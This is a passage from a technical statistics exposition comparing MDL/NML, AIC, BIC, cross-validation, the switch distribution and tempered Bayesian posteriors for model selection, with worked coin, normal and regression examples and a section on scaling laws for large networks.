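With 70 heads, the class of all coins needs 91.9 bits under NML and the fair coin needs 100, so MDL selects the class. With 55 heads, the class needs 103.0 bits, so MDL selects the fair coin. The best-fitting coin saves only 0.7 bits over the fair coin, less than the 3.7 bits that the class adds for complexity. MDL selects the class when there are at least 62 heads or at least 62 tails. A fair coin gives a result that uneven about 2% of the time, and MDL would then wrongly reject it.

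The difference in code length also measures how strong the evidence is. At 70 heads the saving is 8.1 bits. If the coin is fair, a code fixed in advance has less than a 1 in 250 chance of saving that much.

A full description must also identify the class the sender used. With two classes, this adds one bit for either and doesn't affect the comparison, but with infinitely many classes the extra bits can't be ignored. Grünwald gives the example of putting every distribution in its own class. Each class then has zero complexity, so without counting the bits needed to identify the class, MDL would choose the distribution that fits best and would overfit badly. One remedy is to number the classes and add about 2 log₂ j + 1 bits for class number j.

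### How complexity grows with the data

The sum in COMP has one term for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, but we can group the sequences by their best-fitting parameter. All sequences with 70 heads have θ̂ = 0.7, and their probabilities under the 0.7 coin add up to the probability that this coin gives exactly 70 heads, which is 0.087. A fair coin gives exactly 50 heads with probability 0.080, and a coin that always lands heads gives 100 heads with probability 1. Adding these probabilities for all 101 possible numbers of heads gives 13.2.

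In general, the sum adds up, over all parameter values θ, the probability that data from θ have θ as their best fit. For continuous parameters, the probability becomes a density and the sum becomes an integral. Statisticians had long used this calculation for continuous data without a proof. The grouping argument fails for such data because the datasets with one exact value of θ̂ usually have zero volume. Suzuki, Fukuzawa and Yamanishi (2024), in *Foundation of Calculating Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Continuous Probability Models*, supplied the proof using a formula from geometric measure theory. The calculation saves a great deal of work because the new integral has only as many dimensions as there are parameters, while the original has 200 for 100 measurements of two quantities each.

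For large n, the density has a simple form. It depends on the Fisher information,

I(θ) = −E[d²/dθ² ln p(x|θ)],

where x is a single observation drawn from p(x|θ). The Fisher information is the average curvature of the log loss, so it is large where a small change in θ makes a noticeable difference to the data. In regular models, estimates from n observations are approximately normally distributed around the true θ with variance 1/(n I(θ)). The height of this normal curve at its centre is √(n I(θ)/2π). With k parameters, I(θ) is a matrix and the height is (n/2π)^(k/2) √det I(θ). Integrating over θ and taking the logarithm gives

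COMP ≈ (k/2) log₂(n/2π) + log₂ ∫ √det I(θ) dθ.

The error goes to zero as n grows. The second term is the logarithm of the integral, as in Grünwald's tutorial. Grünwald and Roos omit this logarithm from their printed formula.

For the coin, I(θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ)) and the integral of its square root from 0 to 1 is π. With n = 100, the formula gives 2.00 + 1.65 = 3.65 bits, close to the exact 3.72. (Grünwald's tutorial has θ(1 − θ) instead of its reciprocal, which would give only 0.65 bits.) Quadrupling the number of flips adds one bit to the complexity and typically quadruples the code length of the flips themselves.

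The first term depends only on the number of parameters and the amount of data. If we drop everything that stays constant as n grows, leaving just (k/2) log₂ n, we get the criterion statisticians call BIC. Roos reports Rissanen's 1986 result that no universal code can improve on this growth rate, except for a negligible set of sources in the class.

The second term depends on the form of the model. Grünwald illustrates this with two laws from psychophysics that relate the strength of a stimulus, x, to its perceived strength, y. Stevens's law is y = ax^b and Fechner's is y = a ln(x + b), each with added noise. Both have two parameters. When researchers generated many samples of four points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample, Stevens's law still fitted better in 67% of cases. Stevens's law has a larger complexity because it can fit more patterns, including patterns in noise.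 If both laws fit equally well, MDL therefore selects Fechner's.

This agrees with another reading of the complexity, as the logarithm of the number of distributions in the class that can be distinguished using the data. If a class has M members, the sum in COMP equals M minus the total probability of mistakes. A mistake occurs when data from one member fit another better. With enough data, mistakes become rare and COMP approaches log₂ M. In this sense, about 13 coins with different biases can be distinguished using 100 flips.

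The expansion requires far more observations than parameters, and it fails for some classes, including many with redundant parameters. Even the exact definition is hard to apply to a neural network, because nobody can find the best-fitting weights for every possible dataset. Grünwald suggests replacing θ̂ with the estimate the fitting algorithm returns. The complexity then measures how well the model and the algorithm together can fit arbitrary data. It is lower than the usual complexity if the algorithm sometimes misses the best fit.

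### Infinite complexity and luckiness functions

If each item has finitely many possible values, as with coin flips or class labels, the sum in COMP is finite. For data without limits it often diverges. Take n measurements from a normal distribution with known standard deviation σ and unknown mean. If we only count datasets whose average lies between a and b, the integral is

(b − a)√n / (σ√(2π)).

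For 100 measurements with σ = 1 and averages between −10 and 10, this gives a complexity of 6.3 bits. Each doubling of the range adds one bit. With no limit on the range, the complexity is infinite, so no code has bounded regret and NML doesn't exist.

One could restrict the mean to a fixed range, but it is rarely clear where the range should end. Another remedy is a two-part code that first states a range and then uses NML within it. The more general solution is a luckiness function v(θ), which is a non-negative weight on the parameters:

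p(x) = max_θ [p(x|θ) v(θ)] / Σ_y max_θ [p(y|θ) v(θ)].

For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum. Any v that keeps the sum or integral finite is allowed. In the expansion of COMP, v(θ) multiplies the square root inside the integral. *Exact Calculation of Normalized Maximum Likelihood Code Length Using Fourier Analysis* (Suzuki and Yamanishi, 2018) uses luckiness functions to calculate exact code lengths for several standard models.

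For the normal example, let v(μ) = exp(−μ²/200), where μ is the mean. The complexity is now 6.6 bits. The regret is also 6.6 bits if the measurements average zero, but 13.1 bits if they average 30, so the statistician is lucky if the average is near zero. In *Luckiness and Regret in Minimum Description Length Inference*, de Rooij and Grünwald (2011) describe the general aim as a code that performs well in the worst case and even better when the data turn out to be simple.

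A prior has a similar effect on a mixture code. In regular models, the regret of a mixture is approximately

(k/2) log₂(n/2π) + log₂ √det I(θ̂) − log₂ w(θ̂).

The prior contributes only −log₂ w(θ̂) to the regret, which stays roughly constant as the data grow. Jeffreys' prior is proportional to √det I(θ), so it cancels the regret's dependence on θ̂. For large n, the mixture then has the same regret as NML, as long as θ̂ stays away from the edges of the parameter range. At the edges the two regrets agree less closely, as the table shows for 100 heads.

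A luckiness function has a different meaning from a prior. A Bayesian who gives a model a high prior probability considers it likely to be true, or at least acts as if it were. Grünwald and Roos explain that a high luckiness value can express only a hope that the model will predict well while data are scarce. The user may even expect a larger model to predict better once there are more data. A luckiness function also doesn't have to integrate to one. The choice of function is still partly subjective, and on a small dataset it can determine which model is selected. To make it less so, Grünwald and Roos recommend setting aside the first few observations and using their likelihood as v.

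### Minimum message length

Wallace and Boulton published a similar idea in 1968, ten years before Rissanen. Their minimum message length (MML) method also chooses the explanation that gives the shortest two-part message, consisting of the parameter values and then the data. The two methods often behave alike, but Roos considers them fundamentally different because MML is Bayesian and MDL is not. According to *Parsimonious Inference* (2021), the difference is that MML minimises the expected code length under a subjective prior, while MDL minimises the worst-case regret.

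Someone who is confident that most coins are nearly fair would therefore design an MML code with short descriptions for values of θ near 0.5. They would accept a long message for 100 heads because they hardly expect to send it. Under NML, 100 heads has the same regret as any other result.

### Doing without a true model

Rissanen had a philosophical reason to avoid expected code lengths. An expectation requires a distribution that generates the data, and he thought that statisticians should not assume that one exists. In his foreword to Grünwald's *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (2007), he wrote that the objective is "simply to find a good explanation of data", not to estimate a "true" mechanism. On this view, a model class is a language for describing regularities, and noise is what remains to be encoded after those regularities have been described. The same data may therefore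 look noisy under one class and highly regular under another.

This view suits models that are plainly wrong but useful, such as spam filters that treat the words of a message as independent of one another. The NML code has the same regret on every dataset, even when no model in the class resembles the source, so comparing code lengths remains meaningful for such models.

But a regret guarantee only compares a code with the best member of its class on the same data, so it doesn't show whether that member is any good or how well the selected model will predict data outside the sample. Roos notes that proving that better compression leads to better models often requires assuming a true distribution after all, at least for the sake of argument. Grünwald treats such proofs as a sanity check, because if a method can't find the truth even when one of its models is true, there is little reason to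 trust it when none of them is.

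## What AIC, BIC, cross-validation and MDL select for

With 100 coin flips, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) selects the class of all coins over the fair coin if at least 58 flips land heads. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) requires at least 61 heads, and MDL with the NML code requires at least 62. AIC and BIC take the log loss of the best-fitting coin and add a penalty for its one parameter. The penalties differ because the two criteria estimate different quantities.

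### AIC corrects the training loss

Akaike proposed AIC in 1973 to estimate how well a fitted model will predict new data from the same source. Ranking models by expected log loss also ranks them by KL divergence from the source. The training loss underestimates the expected loss, so Akaike calculated by how much. Statisticians usually state the result in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits).

Let ℓ(θ) be the average log loss of parameters θ on new data, and ℓ̂(θ) their average log loss on the n training items. The best parameters, θ*, minimise ℓ, and the fitted parameters, θ̂, minimise ℓ̂. Compared with θ*, the fitted parameters do better on the training items and worse on new data. A smooth function is nearly quadratic close to its minimum, so with enough data both differences are about

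½ (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ*),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ at θ*. Since θ* does not depend on the training items, ℓ̂(θ*) equals ℓ(θ*) on average. The expected gap between ℓ(θ̂) and ℓ̂(θ̂) is therefore twice the average of this expression.

If the model class contains the source, H is the Fisher information matrix, and θ̂ is approximately normal around θ* with covariance H⁻¹/n. Each of the k parameters then adds 1/n to the gap. Over n items, the total training loss is too low by k nats. Akaike's formula doubles everything by convention:

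AIC = −2 ln p(x|θ̂) + 2k.

The result is exact for the mean of a normal distribution with known standard deviation 1. On average, the fitted mean's loss is 1/(2n) lower than the true mean's on the training items and 1/(2n) higher on new ones, so the gap is 1/n.

The derivation of AIC assumes a single smooth optimum away from the edges of the parameter range, many more items than parameters, and a model class that contains the source. *Information criteria for model selection* (Zhang, Yang and Ding, 2023) reviews versions of AIC that relax some of these assumptions. Takeuchi's criterion replaces the parameter count k with a quantity estimated from the data, in case the class does not contain the source. For linear regression on small samples, a corrected AIC adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to the penalty. With 20 parameters and 50 items, this raises the penalty from 40 to about 69.

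### BIC approximates the marginal likelihood

Schwarz derived BIC in 1978 from the marginal likelihood, ∫ p(x|θ) w(θ) dθ, where w is the prior over the parameters θ. If the model classes have equal prior probabilities, the class with the highest marginal likelihood is the most probable given the data.

The Laplace approximation evaluates the integral by treating the likelihood as a normal curve around its peak. Near θ̂, the likelihood is about

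p(x|θ̂) exp[−(n/2)(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Ĥ (θ − θ̂)],

where Ĥ is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ̂ at θ̂. With enough data the peak is so narrow that the prior is nearly constant across it. Integrating the normal curve and taking minus the logarithm gives

−ln p(x|θ̂) + (k/2) ln n − (k/2) ln 2π + ½ ln det Ĥ − ln w(θ̂).

The last three terms stay roughly constant as n grows. Dropping them and doubling the rest gives

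BIC = −2 ln p(x|θ̂) + k ln n.

BIC's penalty, k ln n, is twice the (k/2) ln n that universal codes add to the description length for k parameters, so for large n BIC and the standard forms of MDL usually select the same model class.

This derivation requires a single peak inside the parameter range, a prior that is smooth and positive there, and an invertible Ĥ, but the class need not contain the source. Redundant parameters make Ĥ non-invertible, and a later criterion, WBIC, covers that case. The dropped terms can also matter. For a normal mean with an estimate near zero, they cancel if the prior's standard deviation is 1 but add 2.3 nats if it is 10.

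### One extra parameter at n = 1,000

Suppose class B contains class A and has one more parameter, and there are 1,000 items. AIC selects B if fitting it instead of A raises the log-likelihood by more than 1 nat, and BIC selects B if the gain exceeds ½ ln 1,000 ≈ 3.45 nats.

If the source is already in A, the extra parameter is useless, but it still raises the likelihood by fitting noise. Twice the gain in log-likelihood has approximately the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. AIC therefore admits a useless parameter about 16% of the time, when this value exceeds 2, and BIC with 1,000 items does so about 0.9% of the time, when it exceeds 6.91. AIC's rate is about the same at any large n, while BIC's falls from 3% with 100 items to 0.02% with a million.

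These rates apply to a single comparison. If an analyst tests 100 useless and unrelated predictors separately, AIC selects about 16 of them and BIC about one. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend an extra penalty when the candidates include every subset of many predictors. One such penalty is proportional to ln C(d, k), where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k predictors from d. In coding terms, it accounts for the code length needed to tell the receiver which subset the sender used.

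A parameter can also be nonzero but small. Suppose A contains only the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and B allows any mean. AIC selects B if the sample mean is more than 0.045 from zero, and BIC selects B if it is more than 0.083 from zero. The analyst then estimates the mean as 0 if A is selected, or as the sample mean if B is selected. The table shows the expected squared error of this estimate, in thousandths. Always using B gives an error of 1.00.

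| True mean | AIC selects B | BIC selects B | Error with AIC | Error with BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 0.9% | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 0.03 | 33% | 5% | 1.16 | 1.07 |
| 0.08 | 87% | 46% | 1.48 | 3.95 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Neither AIC nor BIC is always better for prediction. BIC predicts better if the true mean is zero, but much worse if it is 0.08.

### Why no procedure fully achieves both goals

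A selection procedure is consistent if the probability that it selects the smallest class containing the source tends to one as the data grow. BIC is consistent under standard conditions, but AIC is not, because its probability of including useless parameters does not fall to zero.

A procedure is rate-optimal for prediction if, as n grows, its worst-case error over all sources in the class stays within a constant factor of the best possible procedure's. In the normal example the best rate is 1/n, and AIC achieves it, with a worst-case error of about 1.65/n at every sample size. BIC's worst-case error is 4.0/n with 1,000 items and 7.7/n with a million, and the multiplier of 1/n keeps growing in proportion to ln n.

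Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved for linear regression that no consistent procedure is rate-optimal. The normal example shows why. Suppose the true mean is a/√n for a fixed number a. Then the sample mean multiplied by √n is normal with centre a. If the true mean is zero, the centre is 0. These two distributions overlap by the same amount for every n. When the true mean is zero, the probability that a consistent procedure selects B tends to zero. Because of the overlap, that probability must also tend to zero when the true mean is a/√n. The procedure then almost always predicts 0, and its squared error is about a²/n. Since a can be arbitrarily large, no constant multiple of 1/n bounds the worst-case error.

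This argument applies to any method of choosing between A and B, including methods whose penalties depend on the data. Grünwald and Roos report that Yang also showed that averaging the models' predictions does not avoid the conflict.

The theorem is about the worst case at each sample size. For any fixed nonzero mean, BIC eventually selects B almost every time and incurs no extra loss. A weaker goal is therefore achievable, called asymptotic efficiency, which requires that a procedure's loss approach that of the best candidate for each fixed source. BIC is efficient when a candidate is true, and AIC is efficient when no candidate is true but larger ones approximate the source better and better, as when polynomials approximate an exponential curve. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) measures which of these situations the data resemble and uses the result to choose between AIC and BIC, which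 gives efficiency in both situations.

### Cross-validation and forward prediction

Cross-validation estimates the loss on new data by repeatedly setting some items aside, fitting the model to the rest and measuring its loss on the items set aside. Leave-one-out cross-validation sets aside each item in turn. Stone (1977) showed in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion* that, with log loss and maximum likelihood, leave-one-out cross-validation selects the same model as AIC when n is large.

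Leaving out item i shifts the estimate by about H⁻¹gᵢ/n, where gᵢ is the gradient of that item's loss, and raises the item's loss by about gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ/n. If the class contains the source, the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ is H, and the increases over all items add up to k nats. The leave-one-out loss is therefore about −ln p(x|θ̂) + k, which is half of AIC, so selecting by it also adds a single useless parameter about 16% of the time. If the class does not contain the source, the general formula in Stone's argument still applies, but the correction is no longer exactly k.

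Which model cross-validation selects depends on how much data the analyst sets aside for validation. Zhang and colleagues report that cross-validation behaves like BIC if the share of items set aside approaches 100% as n grows. Models fitted to few items have larger estimation errors, so an unnecessary parameter increases prediction error more, and a large validation set makes that increase easier to detect.

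Grünwald and Roos compare leave-one-out cross-validation with MDL's prequential codes, which use "forward" validation, predicting each item only from those before it. Prequential losses add up to a code length, but leave-one-out losses do not, because a receiver would need all the other items to decode any one of them.

Leave-one-out cross-validation and prequential coding also penalise parameters differently. Estimating a parameter from i items, instead of using its best value, raises the expected loss on the next item by about 1/(2i) nats. In leave-one-out, every prediction uses n − 1 items, so these increases total about half a nat. The total training loss is about half a nat below that of the best value, so the leave-one-out loss exceeds the training loss by about 1 nat per parameter, which is AIC's penalty. In a prequential code, the increases are 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on, and their sum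 grows as ½ ln n, as BIC's penalty does. Most of BIC's larger penalty therefore comes from predictions made from few data. An analyst who already has 1,000 items and wants to predict the next one does not need to make such predictions.

### The switch distribution

A larger model can become the better predictor before its total loss falls below that of a smaller one. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, call this the catch-up phenomenon and illustrate it with Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. They predicted the book character by character with two models, one using only the previous character and the other using the previous two. The two-character model has many more parameters to learn. After about 100,000 characters it was 40,000 bits behind, but from then on it predicted better. It made up the deficit only at about 310,000 characters,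 so Bayesian selection favoured the worse predictor for about 210,000 characters.

A code that used the one-character model for the first 100,000 characters and then changed to the other would be 40,000 bits shorter than either at the 310,000 mark. The switch distribution achieves nearly this without knowing the right moment in advance. For two classes it is

p_sw(x₁…xₙ) = Σ_t π(t) p₀(x₁…x_{t−1}) p₁(x_t…xₙ | x₁…x_{t−1}),

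where p₀ and p₁ are universal codes for the smaller and larger class, and π is a prior on the time t of the switch. The code is a mixture over switching times, so it is at most −log₂ π(t) bits longer than one that switches at the best time t. With π(t) = 1/(t(t + 1)), a switch at 100,000 adds at most 33 bits. MDL then selects the larger class if p_sw gives the data a higher probability than p₀ does.

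Van Erven and colleagues proved that this procedure is consistent and, under broad conditions, predicts at the optimal rate. Their result is compatible with Yang's theorem because they measured the loss accumulated over all sample sizes for a fixed source, while Yang let the worst source change with n. Van der Pas and Grünwald (2014), in *Almost the Best of Three Worlds*, used Yang's stricter measure. For two nested exponential families, they proved that the worst-case error is at most of order (ln ln n)/n, compared with (ln n)/n for BIC. As n grows from a thousand to a million, ln ln n rises from 1.9 to 2.6, while ln n doubles.

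Hannan and Quinn's 1979 criterion is simpler and gets the same rate. Its penalty is c ln ln n nats per parameter, and it is consistent if c is greater than 1. With c just above 1 and 1,000 items, adding a parameter must raise the log-likelihood by 1.9 nats, which is between the thresholds of AIC and BIC.

The switch distribution has an advantage for researchers who look at their results before deciding whether to collect more data. If the smaller class is a single distribution and the data come from it, the chance that the switch code is ever more than 10 bits shorter than that distribution's code is below 1 in 1,000, so the bound holds whenever the researcher stops. AIC has no such guarantee, and a researcher who recalculates it after every new item will eventually find it favours including a useless parameter.

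### Choosing a criterion

AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation estimate which fitted model will best predict the next item, given the data already collected. BIC estimates which model class is most probable, assuming equal prior probabilities. MDL selects the class that would have best predicted the whole dataset from the first item onwards. The switch distribution allows the predictor to change as more items arrive.

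Zhang and colleagues consider the common rule of using AIC for prediction and BIC for explanation too simple. BIC often predicts better when a few strong effects stand out from the noise, even if no candidate model is exactly true. A small pilot study looking for genes involved in a disease may do better with AIC, although its purpose is explanation, because researchers can discard a useless gene in a later study but may never examine one that the pilot missed. Analysts who mainly want protection against bad predictions in the worst case also have reason to prefer AIC.

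### What replaces these criteria for large networks

Counting parameters gives absurd results for neural networks. For a network with a million parameters trained on the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR10, AIC's penalty is a million nats, while encoding all the labels with a uniform guess takes only 115,000 nats. AIC would therefore select the uniform guess even if the network gave every correct label a probability of 1. AIC's derivation fails here because it assumes far more training examples than parameters, a single optimum and a training algorithm that finds it.

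Held-out loss requires none of these assumptions. It estimates the expected loss of one trained network, regardless of the number of parameters or the training method, provided that the held-out items are not used to train or choose the model. If losses on individual items have a standard deviation of 1 nat, 10,000 items give a standard error of 0.01 nats. Leave-one-out cross-validation would require a separate training run for every item.

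For the largest models, even one training run per candidate is too expensive. Researchers therefore train many small models and fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts held-out loss from size and data. A common form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is the loss that more of either would not remove. The selection problem is now to find the model size with the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this by comparing models of different sizes at each of several computing budgets and fitting a curve to the best sizes.

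These forecasts can be accurate far outside the fitted range. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a mean error of 0.26% on five new networks trained on particle-collision data with up to 113 times as much computation as any run in the fit. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) used language models of 14 and 30 million parameters to predict the losses of models 2 to 20 times larger, with a typical error of about 8%. It also found that validation loss was enough to predict benchmark performance, whatever the training settings.

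*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling laws hard to reproduce, and unreliable when fitted to small models. In its own experiments, scaling was regular down to a few million parameters, but only with rigorous tuning. The formula for scaling laws is also in dispute. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found that the effects of model size and data are not simply additive, and that a formula with an interaction between them fits better.

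Choosing between such formulas is a model selection problem in which each data point is a whole training run. The runs are few and the formulas have few parameters, so cross-validation again takes little compute. *Skaling* (2026) compares formulas by five-fold cross-validation and by their errors on larger runs left out of the fit, including models with up to 25 billion parameters. The larger runs are a separate test because cross-validation within the small runs measures only interpolation.

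## When the shortest code picks a poor predictor

The model with the shortest code can predict new data worse than another model does. This can happen if the model class is misspecified, meaning that none of its members is the true source of the data. It can also happen with a correct class if the dataset is small, because the code length includes predictions made before the model had learned much.

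### What consistency proofs rely on

Suppose the data x come from a distribution p, and someone has fixed another distribution q in advance. The average of q(x)/p(x) under p is at most 1, as in the proof that the KL divergence is never negative. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 reaches 2^K with probability at most 2^(−K). Therefore

P(the code for q is at least K bits shorter than the code for p) ≤ 2^(−K).

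Grünwald and Roos call this the no-hypercompression inequality. It also holds for many competitors at once. If a two-part code gives each competitor q a prior weight w(q), naming q takes −log₂ w(q) bits. The chance that q still saves K bits after counting the bits that name it is at most w(q)2^(−K). The weights add up to at most one, so the chance that at least one competitor saves that much is at most 2^(−K).

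Consistency requires more, because every q that differs noticeably from p must eventually lose. One proof selects the distribution with the largest w(q)q(x)^η, for some power η between 0 and 1. This amounts to counting the bits that name a distribution 1/η times. For a single item, let A be the average of (q/p)^η under p, which is below 1 whenever q differs from p. For n independent items the average is Aⁿ, so by Markov's inequality

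P(q beats p) ≤ Aⁿ w(q)/w(p).

Summing this over all q whose A is at most some a < 1 gives at most aⁿ/w(p), which goes to zero as n grows. With η = 1 the average is exactly 1, so the argument fails. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, note that general consistency theorems for two-part codes hold for any power below 1, while the ordinary code needs further assumptions.

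If the class does not contain the source, the best we can hope to find is the member p̃ with the smallest KL divergence from the source. The proof needs the average of (q/p̃)^η under the true source to be below 1, and nothing guarantees this. Grünwald and van Ommen consider a class of two coins, with heads probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. If the real coin has probability 0.6, the 0.8 coin is the better model, so it is p̃ and the 0.2 coin is q. The ratio q/p̃ is 1/4 for heads and 4 for tails, so with η = 1 the average is 0.6/4 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.75. With η = 1/4 it is 0.99, and any positive η below 0.29 keeps it under 1.

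With two coins, the ordinary code still selects the better one after enough tosses. The failure persists only if there are so many competing models that some always fit by chance.

### A lucky classifier with the shortest code

In 2004, Grünwald and Langford constructed a case where the shortest code picks a poor predictor, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*. The labels are fair coin flips. One good classifier is wrong on a random 20% of examples. There are also infinitely many bad classifiers, which are always right on easy examples and independently have a 50% chance of being right on each hard one. If 70% of examples are hard, each bad classifier is wrong on 35% of all examples.

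Suppose there are 100,000 training examples, about 70,000 of them hard. A given bad classifier predicts all the hard ones correctly with probability 2^(−70,000), so the first several times 2^70,000 bad classifiers almost certainly include one with no training errors. Specifying that classifier takes about 70,000 bits, and the labels then need no extra bits. The good classifier takes only a few bits to specify, but describing its errors takes about 72,200 bits, since the entropy of a 20% error rate is 0.722 bits per example. The two-part code therefore selects the bad classifier with no training errors. More data does not help, because both code lengths grow in proportion to the number of examples.

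Grünwald and Langford proved that Bayesian prediction, which averages over all the classifiers, can fail in the same way. In their construction, its error rate can exceed the best classifier's by up to 16 percentage points. They also proved that its long-run error rate cannot exceed the entropy of the best classifier's error rate, because each mistake adds at least one bit to the Bayesian code length. For a best error rate of 5%, this limit is 29%.

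The class is misspecified because the code assumes that each classifier's chance of error is the same on every input, and here it varies with the input. The result also depends on a prior under which naming the k-th classifier takes only about log₂ k bits. If naming takes twice as many, the example above no longer works, but the code can still pick a classifier with a 2% error rate when the best has 1%. A criterion that adds √(L/2n) to the training error rate, where L is essentially the classifier's description length in nats, avoids the problem. It gives the lucky classifier a score of 0.49 and the good one about 0.21.

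### Ordinary regression with easy points

Grünwald and van Ommen looked for the same failure in a less artificial setting, linear regression with standard priors. The response was 0.1 times the sum of four features, plus normal noise with variance 1/40. Each candidate model used the first 0, 1, 2, … or 50 features. In a second version, they used coin flips to replace about half of the points with "easy" ones, whose features and response were all exactly zero. They doubled the noise variance on the remaining points to keep the average the same. The four-feature model was still the best candidate, but every candidate wrongly assumed that the noise variance was the same at every point.

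Bayesian model averaging worked very well without the easy points, but adding them led it to put most of its weight on models with far too many features. Its squared error was then about three times the best model's until the sample reached about 100 points. With 100 candidate features instead of 50, it needed much more data to recover. AIC, BIC and cross-validation also had severe problems. The experiments suggest, but do not prove, that with infinitely many features the predictions would never recover.

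The log loss, however, was excellent. After about 90 points, the Bayesian mixture's code was more than 30 nats shorter than the best single model's. If that model had generated the data, the chance of this would be below one in ten trillion, by the no-hypercompression inequality. The mixture predicted very little noise at zero, where half the points lay, and this shortened its code by more than bad predictions elsewhere lengthened it. A mixture of regression models is not one of the models, so it can have a short code even though the models in it predict badly. This cannot happen if the class of models is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. Grünwald and van Ommen accept that someone who cares only about log loss should use the ordinary Bayesian mixture.

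### Learning a lower power from the data

Their repair is to use a tempered posterior, which weights each parameter value by

w(θ) p(x|θ)^η.

The power η is also known as the learning rate, though it has nothing to do with the step size in neural network training. With η = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and with η = 0 the data have no influence. A suitable value depends on the unknown source, so the SafeBayes algorithm estimates it:

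1. Choose a list of powers, such as 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on down to 1/256.
2. For each power and each item i, compute the tempered posterior from the first i − 1 items.
3. Draw a single θ from that posterior and calculate its expected log loss on item i, averaged over the draw.
4. Add up these losses over all items, and select the power with the smallest total.

The marginal likelihood would use the log loss of the mixture in step 3. This tends to select a power near 1, because the mixture's log loss is misleadingly good. Averaging the log losses of the individual models removes this advantage.

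In a polynomial version of the regression experiment, SafeBayes selected a power of about 0.4 at 100 points. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as many points as it did without the easy ones, as expected when half the points carry little information. Its main drawback is computation, since it needs a new posterior after every item for each of the 25 powers listed above. SafeBayes was also slightly worse than ordinary Bayesian averaging when the model was correct. Its convergence theorem requires bounded likelihood ratios, which normal distributions do not have. The theorem also applies to an average of the posteriors from all sample sizes.

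*Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) shows that if the tempered and ordinary posteriors are both consistent, they concentrate on the same distributions, even when the model is misspecified. A fixed power below 1 therefore helps mainly when the conditions for consistency fail at power 1. Many researchers also use tempering to correct overconfident uncertainty estimates, but *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) shows that in general no single power can correct them for all parameters.

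Several rules exist for choosing the power, and some fail on simple models. One recent rule is based on checking whether data simulated from the fitted model resemble the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that, for a normal linear model with known variance, this check gives the same result for every power.

It is less clear whether harmful misspecification is common in real data. *Bayesian Latent Space Models for Graphs Are Misspecified* (2026) applied SafeBayes to models of real networks, and SafeBayes selected a power below 1 every time. This is weak evidence that ordinary Bayesian inference would stay wrong with more data, because in one of Grünwald and van Ommen's regression settings, SafeBayes usually selected 1/2 or 1/4 even though both the model and the prior were correct.

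### Early predictions count as much as late ones

The code length from the marginal likelihood equals, by the chain rule of probability, the total log loss of predicting each item from those before it. The first prediction depends only on the prior, but its loss counts as much as the loss of the last. This equal weighting gives rise to the catch-up phenomenon.

Suppose the data are normal with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 1, and two models differ only in their prior for the unknown mean. Both priors are centred at zero, but one has a standard deviation of 1,000 and the other 0.1. The table gives each model's expected log loss minus that of the true source, in bits.

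| Prediction | Wide prior | Narrow prior |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 9.24 | 0.46 |
| Item 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Item 3 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Item 21 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Total for items 1 to 20 | 11.4 | 7.7 |

The wide prior gives better predictions from the third item on, but after 20 items the code for the narrow prior is still 3.7 bits shorter on average, which corresponds to odds of 13 to 1 in its favour. The wide prior does not catch up until item 35. Widening it further, to 10,000, would add 3.3 bits to its total code length and hardly change any prediction after the first.

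Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, argue that the marginal likelihood measures how probable the training data were under the prior, while practitioners usually want to know how well the trained model will predict. In one experiment they generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, then compared a nine-frequency model with a three-frequency model that was too simple to fit the curve. The log marginal likelihood was 53.8 nats for the simple model and 28.9 for the correct one. The correct model predicted better after about 50 points, but the simple one had the higher marginal likelihood up to 296 points.

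Their partial remedy is the conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the first m − 1 predictions:

Σ_{i=m}^{n} log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Conditioning on 85 of the 100 points put the correct model ahead, 28.9 nats to 11.45. Using a prior that made smaller waves more likely at higher frequencies, as in the true source, also solved the problem. With that prior, the nine-frequency model predicted well from both small and large samples and had the higher full marginal likelihood.

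Lotfi and colleagues also compared 25 image classifiers of different sizes. With a narrow prior on the weights, networks with higher estimated marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate. With wide priors the correlation became negative, although the width of the prior hardly affected accuracy. The conditional marginal likelihood correlated positively with accuracy for both narrow and wide priors. Some of the negative correlation may come from the Laplace approximation used to estimate the marginal likelihood, which covers only one peak of the posterior and heavily penalises the number of parameters. The small examples do not have this weakness, because their marginal likelihoods can be calculated exactly.

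### Replies, and what the early terms are good for

Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, had already shown that the two criteria are closely related. The marginal likelihood of exchangeable data does not depend on their order, so one can average the log of the chain rule over all orderings. The average log probability of the next item after n − m items is then the leave-m-out cross-validation score, averaged over every way of leaving out m items. The log marginal likelihood is the sum of these scores for m from 1 to n.

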